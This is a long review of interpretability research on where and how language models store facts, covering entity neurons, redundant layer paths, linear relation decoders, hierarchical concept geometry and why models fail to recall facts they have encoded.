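In the reverse experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then turned up one entity's neuron, such as Obama's, at that position. When the model saw the real name, the first token of the right answer was among its top five predictions for 109 questions about the 131 entities. With the placeholder and the right entity's neuron, this was still true for 69 of those questions (63.3%). With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, it was true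 for two (1.8%).

Turning on one neuron can therefore be enough to make a model answer as if it had read a name. The 63.3% is somewhat inflated, because Yona and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 200 for each entity and reported the best result, which gave the model more chances to succeed by luck. But luck doesn't explain a gap this large.

Other models gave much weaker results:

| Model | Candidates that passed the suppression test | Of these, entities recalled from a placeholder |
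|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 of 200 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 of 200 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 of 200 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 200 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 of 200 | 5 |

Candidate neurons outside the Qwen family also tended to be deeper in the network and less concentrated in a few layers. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also reduced performance on the control entity. Qwen2.5-7B may be unusual, or its neurons may just be easier to find with a method that looks for one neuron at a time.

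Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some entities share a neuron. In the full list, Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measured activations at the end of the name. These neurons seem to respond to something between a word and an entity. They can't be responding to a string of letters alone, because the candidate neuron for Paris stayed the same when the name was written in other scripts.

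The neuron for Obama also doesn't have to contain the facts about Obama. It adds multiples of one fixed vector, whatever the question. That vector could be a sum that already includes "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic", or it could just identify Obama and leave later layers to supply the rest. The second possibility fits better with Google DeepMind's study of athletes, in which several MLP layers had to process a name after the first two layers had assembled it. A direct test would be to turn on the neuron while switching off the later MLP layers at that position. If the model still answered correctly, the vector must have contained the answers.

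### More than one route to the same fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* measured how much the later layers contribute to recalling a fact. It tested 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find which layers the vector at the subject's name has to pass through for the model to answer correctly.

They first found the layer after which the vector needs no more processing. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the vector at Merkel's name after a given layer into all higher layers, which kept it from changing further. The earliest layer from which the model still answered "German" was, on average, layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

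They next tried to skip layers before that point. In the layers they wanted to skip, they used vectors from a second prompt, about Bill Gates, and moved Merkel's vector past them. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", those layers weren't necessary. In their illustration, Merkel's vector could jump to layer 4 but not to layer 5, because the model then gave Gates's language. From layer 4 it could jump to layer 8. They found a short path through the network by always taking the longest jump that worked.

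The average path used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. No single layer was enough for most facts. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama. Most of Llama's paths therefore ran through the first few layers in order.

When the researchers let a path end later, they found another path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and skipped many more layers. On average, they ended at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other.

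If a fact existed only in the parameters of layer 4, no path that avoided layer 4 could retrieve it. So the alternative paths suggest that models store some facts more than once. They don't prove that there are two complete copies, because two paths counted as different even if they shared some layers. The results also depended on how the researchers filled the skipped layers. When they used Merkel's own earlier vector instead of vectors from the Gates prompt, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 18 on average, rather than layer 14.

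It is also unclear whether a model ever uses the alternative paths when nobody is interfering with it. The researchers say these paths may be left over from training. Even unused paths would matter to anyone trying to delete a fact, because disabling the normal path might leave another one open.

Their results may also explain what Hase and colleagues found. If the vector has to pass through several layers before the answer is available, editing any of those layers can change the answer, even if that layer stores nothing about the fact.

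### Can anyone read a single neuron?

The evidence so far suggests that most facts involve many neurons. Each neuron could still represent a single concept, such as Germany or languages. Or each could respond to several unrelated things, in which case we would learn almost nothing from a list of the neurons involved in a fact.

For years, most researchers expected the jumble. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, though the most natural units of the computation, are not natural units for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts as

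(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each vector with itself is about 1 and with either of the others about −0.5, so later layers can separate the concepts as long as they rarely occur together. But all three concepts involve the first neuron, so its value alone doesn't show which one the network has detected. With thousands of neurons, the combinations overlap much less, just as the keys of facts do in a large matrix. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into a larger set of cleaner features, with only a few active at a time.

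Opinion has shifted since then. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) went much further. It argues that a network short of neurons makes them coarser, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original examples of superposition in image models and now considers them mistakes.

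Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons seem to have mixed jobs only because they came to respond to related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata offers the 90% as a rough guide, since it depends on which activations are weak enough to ignore and what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for Trump also responds weakly to people associated with him.

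The following month, his colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

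*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an anonymous reply published soon afterwards, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues' count for the model Goodfire tested had also left out neurons that are active for every token. With those included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%.

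Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a neuron can have a clear function even if the model needs 286,000 of them at once. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate, which is the more important claim for reading facts out of a network. All of these measurements count the neurons that a model needs to predict text of any kind, including its grammar and punctuation, so they don't isolate the neurons needed for facts.

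In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at facts, examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, even though the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

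They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall.

The "John" neuron shows that a neuron can be readable without storing a fact. Its incoming weights and the layers below link the Gospel to John by making the neuron fire for that question. Removing the neuron would weaken both the answer about the Gospel and the answer about the software.

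### Different searches find different things

At first sight, the attempts to locate facts contradict each other, because they point to nearly every part of the network:

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Neurons at the blank that make the right answer more likely | Mostly the top layers of 12 |
| Meng and colleagues | Vectors at the end of the name that bring back the right answer | Middle layers, with a peak at layer 15 of 48 |
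| Yona and colleagues | Neurons that respond to a name whatever the question | First six layers of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B |
| *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* | Layers that the name's vector has to pass through | Up to about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen |

Differences in where each study looked in the sentence explain most of the disagreement. A neuron that identifies Ireland has to act before the model can retrieve anything about Ireland, so it makes sense that such neurons are found in early layers, at the name. At the blank, a neuron in a high layer is close to the output and may only make "Dublin" a more likely output after other parts of the network have retrieved it. The models also differ in age, size and design, so there is no reason to expect the layer numbers to match.

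Studies still disagree about how many neurons matter. Yona and colleagues could wipe out most recall about Obama through one neuron, whereas Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many to make a model get one fact wrong. But the Obama neuron affects all of the model's knowledge about him, so it is probably not where the model stores any particular fact, such as his wife's name. One neuron can be enough to block access to a subject even if the facts about it involve hundreds. The difference between models may matter too, since Shone and Dunlap's example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where Yona and colleagues had little success with single neurons.

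The capacity of neurons is another reason to expect facts to share them. A neuron in BERT-base has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. If each weight could hold the two bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in other models, the neuron could hold about 3,000 bits, enough for some 190 birth dates. A network that reserved one neuron for each fact would leave nearly all of this capacity unused. Training on far more facts than there are neurons should therefore lead to sharing.

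A fact does not seem to have its own place in the network the way a record does in a database. Some parts of the network matter far more than others to a given fact, and in at least one model a single neuron can control access to a whole subject. But researchers have not isolated a set of parameters that contains one fact and nothing else.

Someone who wants to remove a fact from a model may be tempted to block access to it instead. A model with Obama's neuron reversed behaves as if it had forgotten him, although the parameters in all other layers are unchanged. "Unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget a dangerous subject, seem to have a similar effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that had undergone such training on cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the hazardous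 knowledge rather than remove it.

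## Is the stored knowledge organised?

A network can spread its facts over many shared neurons and still organise them. In a simple matrix memory, the keys for France and Japan can point in any direction, so France's key doesn't indicate that France is a country or that it is in Europe. Each fact is a separate association. But training could also give countries similar vectors, place nearby cities close together, and make the same offset lead from any country's vector to its capital's.

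### One formula per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such a step. They tried to replace everything a model does between processing a name and giving the answer with one formula per relation:

o = Ws + b

Here, s is the vector at the last token of the subject's name, taken from an intermediate layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the offset b are the same for every subject. For the relation "plays the instrument", they have to map the vector for Miles Davis to one that predicts "trumpet" and the vector for Carol Jantsch to one that predicts "tuba".

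Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model instead of training it. If s changes slightly, o changes slightly too, and a matrix J of these rates of change describes how the model behaves near one subject s₀:

o ≈ o₀ + J(s − s₀)

This is like approximating a curve by its tangent. They averaged J over eight subjects to get W, and averaged o₀ − Js₀ to get b. They also multiplied W by a constant, because the tangents underestimated how much o changes. If the model's computation were strongly nonlinear, tangents taken at eight musicians would work poorly for a ninth.

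The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and used only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the linear formula predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The formula did worst where the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible names.

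The formula also works in reverse. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues calculated the change in his vector s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", roughly W⁻¹(o′ − o), and added it to s. Such changes succeeded most often for the relations that the formula predicted well (a correlation of 0.84). This is better evidence than a successful probe, because changing the vector changed the model's output.

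They also tried to mislead GPT-J, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and having the model complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the right answer first only 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time.

### What the formulas pick out

GPT-J dates from 2021, but the basic result has held up in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation for OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model's answers for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

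To find out why relations differ so much, they put each name into the neutral prompt "X is known for". From the name's vector, they estimated how likely the model was to produce each word, and checked how highly the answer ranked. This ranking uses no information about the relation, yet it correlated with the formula's success across 28 relations (0.74). In six other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. For example, a country's capital tends to rank highly when the prompt contains the country's name, but an actor's father hardly ever ranks highly when it contains the actor's name. The formula therefore seems to work best for attributes that the model already makes prominent when it processes the name.

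Some of the successes mean little, because when the model named a person's university, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. The formula could match that token without identifying any university.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested what Ws and b each contribute, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The formula for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22. When they replaced its Ws with the one from the formula for largest cities but kept its b, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With b alone, it gave none. So Ws seems to supply what the model has retrieved about the country, and b seems to specify that the answer should be a capital. The reverse swap worked less well, reducing the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

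*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation and found more of this sharing. The formulas for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, each matching about 65% of the answers. Formulas involving countries also worked for one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues concluded that the formulas extract broad properties, such as country or gender, rather than specific relations. They found the same pattern in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

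The stored knowledge has a kind of order, but a coarse one. Christ and colleagues compressed 47 matrices, containing 788 million numbers in total, into a shared structure with under a million, and it fitted the data better than the original formulas. On unseen facts from a larger set of 79 relations, though, the compressed formulas were right only 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always giving each relation's most common answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fit also varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation.

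### Facts in the vectors themselves

Training can produce this kind of structure even when the facts are random. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on up to 16 random relations between 4,096 subjects and 4,096 possible answers. The models learned a vector for each subject that was roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes. If Merkel were one of the subjects, her vector would contain parts for "German" and "Hamburg", and the MLP layer would only have to select the part that answers the question.

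They tested this by freezing the MLP layer, inventing a new set of facts and calculating new subject vectors to encode them. The model then answered many questions about the new facts without further training. The MLP layer had evidently learned to select an attribute rather than storing the original facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this arrangement only needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to R log N, for R relations and N subjects. When they made the vectors too short, 78% to 84% of the model's errors were other attributes of the right subject, as if it had answered "Hamburg", Merkel's birthplace, when asked for her mother tongue.

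They also looked for attributes in five pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that three of the models knew, linear probes found the right first token 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best in the later part of the network, not at the input. Unlike in the small models, earlier layers have to build most of the subject's vector, so their parameters must still hold many of the facts. The probes can't show whether these models select attributes in the same way as the small ones.

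### A map of the world

Some facts are quantities, such as dates and positions on a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the vector at the end of its name. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates for places not used to train the probe. Probes accounted for 84% of the variation in the years historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in coordinates within New York City.

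Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only represent which country a place is in. The probe could then produce a map by learning where each country lies from its training data. To test this, they withheld whole countries from that data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the average error rose from 7% to 16% when they withheld the place's country.

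The probe tended to place the withheld countries in the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. This suggests that the model represents some geography beyond country names. This knowledge could still be a set of regions, such as "Southeast Asia", rather than a continuous map. In New York City, withholding a borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, which is close to guessing.

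A model's activations might contain a good map that the model doesn't use when it answers. Gurnee and Tegmark partly addressed this objection by studying a neuron in Llama 2 7B whose activation followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences ending in "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activation at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The model can therefore use a signal that works like a date scale, but three prompts about dates are weak evidence that it uses a map of places.

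A rough world map also doesn't give a model much knowledge of individual cities. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three recent open models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London. GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 did worse than descriptions picked at random, and Gemma 4 did only slightly better. The paper tested answers rather than activations, but its results fit the poor ones for New York.

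### Categories within categories

A well-organised store would also place Cairo in Egypt, Egypt in Northern Africa and Northern Africa in Africa. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) propose how models represent such hierarchies. In their proposal, categories on the same level, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the directions that distinguish mammals from birds, so moving a vector from mammal to bird does not change its "animal" component. Park and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

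Two online replies, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and the fuller *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. This seriously weakens the geometric argument, because even random vectors would be nearly perpendicular. A better test is whether the vectors reveal which category belongs to which. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) recovered WordNet's subcategories from embeddings with an F1 score of up to 77.1 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missed and false links).

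Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the method of Hernandez and colleagues to whole hierarchies. They fitted a formula from child to parent on some branches and tested it on others. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. They then added and subtracted the resulting directions to see, for example, whether this would make a model rank Germany above France as the country of Paris. They used only links that the models already identified correctly in multiple-choice questions.

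| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: parent read correctly | Llama 3.1 8B: answer changed as intended | Qwen3 14B: parent read correctly | Qwen3 14B: answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents' labels, accuracy fell below 2% in every model they tested, so the formulas had captured real links between children and parents. The gap between reading a category from the activations and using it to steer the answer is largest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the activations contain the category but steering along the direction that reveals it has little effect on the answer.

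Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each level of a hierarchy, and the results for different levels sometimes contradict each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the formulas placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and classed dolphins as cetaceans but also as fish. A database that derived the region from the country could not return the first pair. Some of these contradictions may come from fitting each level separately.

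*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchy in the vectors to which words occur together in text, so the hierarchy doesn't require the model to have learned a system of categories.

### Directions for true and false

A model trained on the internet has met many false statements, so it might help the model to mark statements as true or false. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for such a mark by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

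t = mean(true) − mean(false)

Moving activations along such a direction could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse.

Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes can fail on negated sentences, and the truth directions Marks and Tegmark identified seemed to differ between positive and negative statements. A probe that only responded to the association between Paris and "capital of France" would fail in this way, because "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same association. The evidence is stronger for directions that track truth in certain kinds of sentence than for a single direction that tracks truth in general. Even a perfect truth direction would only label statements as true or false, without connecting one fact to another.

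### Does training produce order?

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that small models arrange facts they learn one at a time, even though nothing obvious forces them to. The researchers trained models from scratch on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central point. The training examples gave the links between neighbouring points, in both directions. For some of the paths, the models also learned to name the first point after the centre when given the far end of the path.

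On graphs with up to 50,000 points, models reached as much as 100% accuracy on paths for which they had seen only the individual links. With ordinary associative memory, a model would have to look up the previous point repeatedly, up to ten times in the largest tests, before producing a single word. That should be extremely hard to learn without help on the intermediate steps.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by contrasting two ways of scoring whether point v belongs with point u:

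- In a lookup, the score is k(u)ᵀWk(v). The vectors k are arbitrary, and W records which pairs occurred together.
- In a map, the score is g(u)·g(v). The vectors g themselves are close together for points that are close in the graph, even if the two points never occurred together.

If a model's vectors are arranged like a map, all the points of one path can lie close together, so the model can find the first point in a single step. The models' vectors were arranged this way, including in models trained only on links, with no task that rewarded the arrangement.

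Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out the obvious explanations for why networks form a map rather than a lookup. The networks had room for a lookup, and small ones could learn the links that way when the researchers froze the points' vectors. The map wasn't easier to learn, since on a tiny graph it took about a hundred training steps to form and a lookup took two. It doesn't need less space either. In a very simple network, they trace the map to a tendency of training to emphasise the broadest patterns in the graph, but they leave open why transformers form one.

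In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) are much less confident that training produces order. They compared small networks that each draw a single image, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, an open-ended experiment in evolving images, and they trained others in the usual way to draw the same images. The outputs were the same, but the trained networks were disorganised inside. They call such a representation fractured, because the network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. In a language model, fracture might mean that a better method of arithmetic learned for calculus did not carry over to physics.

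Both results can be true, because a network can place related points close together and still have several redundant mechanisms for using them. But neither experiment used a language model trained on ordinary text, and Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis.

Studies of pretrained models give some support to each side. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes mostly carried over from one kind of place to another, such as from cities to natural landmarks, and Christ and colleagues' formulas carried over between kinds of subject. Both results count against severe fracture. But Sakata and colleagues found that models represent hierarchies of places, people and organisms in separate sets of directions, although each set is arranged similarly. Elhelo and colleagues found partly different parameters for the same fact in different task formats, which looks even more like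 fracture.

It is hard to judge how serious this disorder is in a language model. Kumar and colleagues could recognise it in their trained networks because they had better-organised networks that produced the same images, but nobody has a better-organised version of Llama for comparison.

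## Can a model store a fact and still fail to state it?

A model may answer a question wrongly because its parameters don't contain the fact, or because the question fails to bring out a fact they do contain. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compare the first case to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. Developers can address the first problem with more parameters or more training text, but the second calls for better ways of using what the model already stores.

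### Ten questions about each fact

To tell the two cases apart, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It covers 2,150 facts, each of which links two things. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The test has ten questions about this fact:

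- Two come with the article's text up to the bassist's name. The model has to continue the text in one, and answer a question about the bassist in the other.
- Four come without the text. Two ask for the bassist, and two "reverse" questions ask for the band. Within each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other sounds like something a person would type.
- Four repeat the previous four as multiple choice.

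The model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The model passes a question if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. It has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two questions asked with the article's text. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four open questions asked without that text. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for the encoding test, but ran the knowledge test both with and without it. They tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million answers.

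| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of them. Thinking reduced these failures to 11% and 12%.

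Without thinking, Gemma 3 1B could recall about 6% of the facts it had encoded, while Gemma 3 27B could recall about 47%. These figures don't quite support Calderon and colleagues' conclusion from the Gemma models that greater size improves storage but not necessarily recall. Recall failures make up a larger share of the larger model's errors mainly because it has encoded so many more facts.

The test for knowing a fact is also stricter than the test for encoding it, because a model has to pass four questions instead of one. If a model passed each of the four questions 90% of the time, independently, it would know only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the facts. Answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four for about 65%. The strict test is the right one for a knowledge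 base, where every query should find the record, but the headline figures understate how often someone who asks only for the bassist's name would get the right answer.

### Which facts get lost

Rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has encoded them. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

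This changes the usual explanation of why models do badly on rare facts, which is that the models never learned them. But the 5-point gap is small partly because encoding rates are close to their maximum. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones not to be encoded, and 2.4 times as likely to be encoded but not recalled, though most of the errors on rare facts were still recall failures.

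Twelve of the 13 models also did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both for 74% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9% in the forward direction. The difference disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models had stored the link in a form that works in both directions, and that only recall failed.

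That may go too far, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it, as Davidson and colleagues found. The options can also help a model rule out wrong answers. In the reverse question about Love and Money, one wrong option is Friends Again, which a model could rule out because the question names it as the members' former band.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between the article's wording and the more natural one, and none showed a significant difference in overall success. A model could still lose some facts and gain others when the wording changed, since this could leave its overall success about the same.

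### Could the surrounding text give the answer away?

A model might meet the definition of encoding without ever having stored the fact, because it could work out the missing answer from the text before it, which averages about 116 words.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to guess, such as "Iran" after a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz. Only 12,031 of 33,709 candidates passed this and two other checks. But their instructions include "first modern Olympics" as an example of a suitable answer, after a passage about an ancient stadium in Athens that hosted some opening and closing ceremonies after it was refurbished. A model that knew only where the modern Games began could probably complete that passage. The example isn't in the final test, but similar facts may be.

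Raising the threshold for counting a fact as encoded from 0.5 to 0.99 hardly changed the results for the strongest models. This rules out lucky guesses, but not inference, because a model that could infer the answer without having stored it would do so all eight times.

The problem doesn't affect the main result much. Gemini 3 Pro could recall about 15% of the facts only with thinking enabled, and it did so without the article's text. So the evidence that it had stored these facts doesn't depend on the passage. The doubt mostly concerns the 11% of facts that count as encoded by this definition but that the model couldn't recall even with thinking. It may not have stored some of them. Running the same test on articles about events after a model's training would show how many answers the passages give away.

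The finding that encoding is nearly complete also applies only to the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often repeat. It doesn't apply to the obscure facts Li used to estimate model sizes.

### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Researchers can also examine a model's activations for facts it stores but fails to state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

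For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways and measured how well each score ranked them:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, the resulting ranking was correct for five pairs. A linear probe, trained on other questions to predict correctness from the model's activations, ranked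 all eight correctly.

The probe did better than every other score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best other score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that models can tell right answers from wrong ones better than their output suggests. It is weaker evidence that they could have stated those answers, because the probe reads activations only after the model has been given the answer. Some correct answers would also rank first by chance, especially when there are few distinct wrong ones. The Volvo example isn't ideal either, since an answer that repeats a word from the question may look right for that reason alone.

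Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples improved accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to sample sets that lacked it, the probe's choice was right 32% of the time. This isn't a usable method, because it requires already knowing the answer, but it shows how much accuracy the models lose by never generating the right answer.

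### Why thinking helps with one-step questions

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The reason for this benefit is less obvious than in mathematics, because naming the club where Oasis played their first concert, for instance, takes only one fact. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For example, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

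Thinking made these models more consistent, and they answered more questions correctly nearly every time. This counts against the explanation that thinking makes answers more varied, so that a right one turns up now and then. By contrast, the Gemma 3 models were not trained to think, and when prompted to reason step by step, they got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently.

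Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps, using models that can switch it on and off. Their detailed experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of 1,000 questions: SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and simpler questions from EntityQuestions. Thinking didn't help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main reason it helps.

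First, they replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The share of right answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later positions can use what earlier ones have computed. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

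Filler never helped as much as real thinking. To find out what the content of the thinking added, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking. They removed any statement that gave away the answer, put the remaining facts in the prompt, and switched thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, and the facts helped much more than filler of the same length.

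For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. When allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly without thinking when given the list with the tenth king removed. When given filler instead of the list, it incorrectly named the seventh king.

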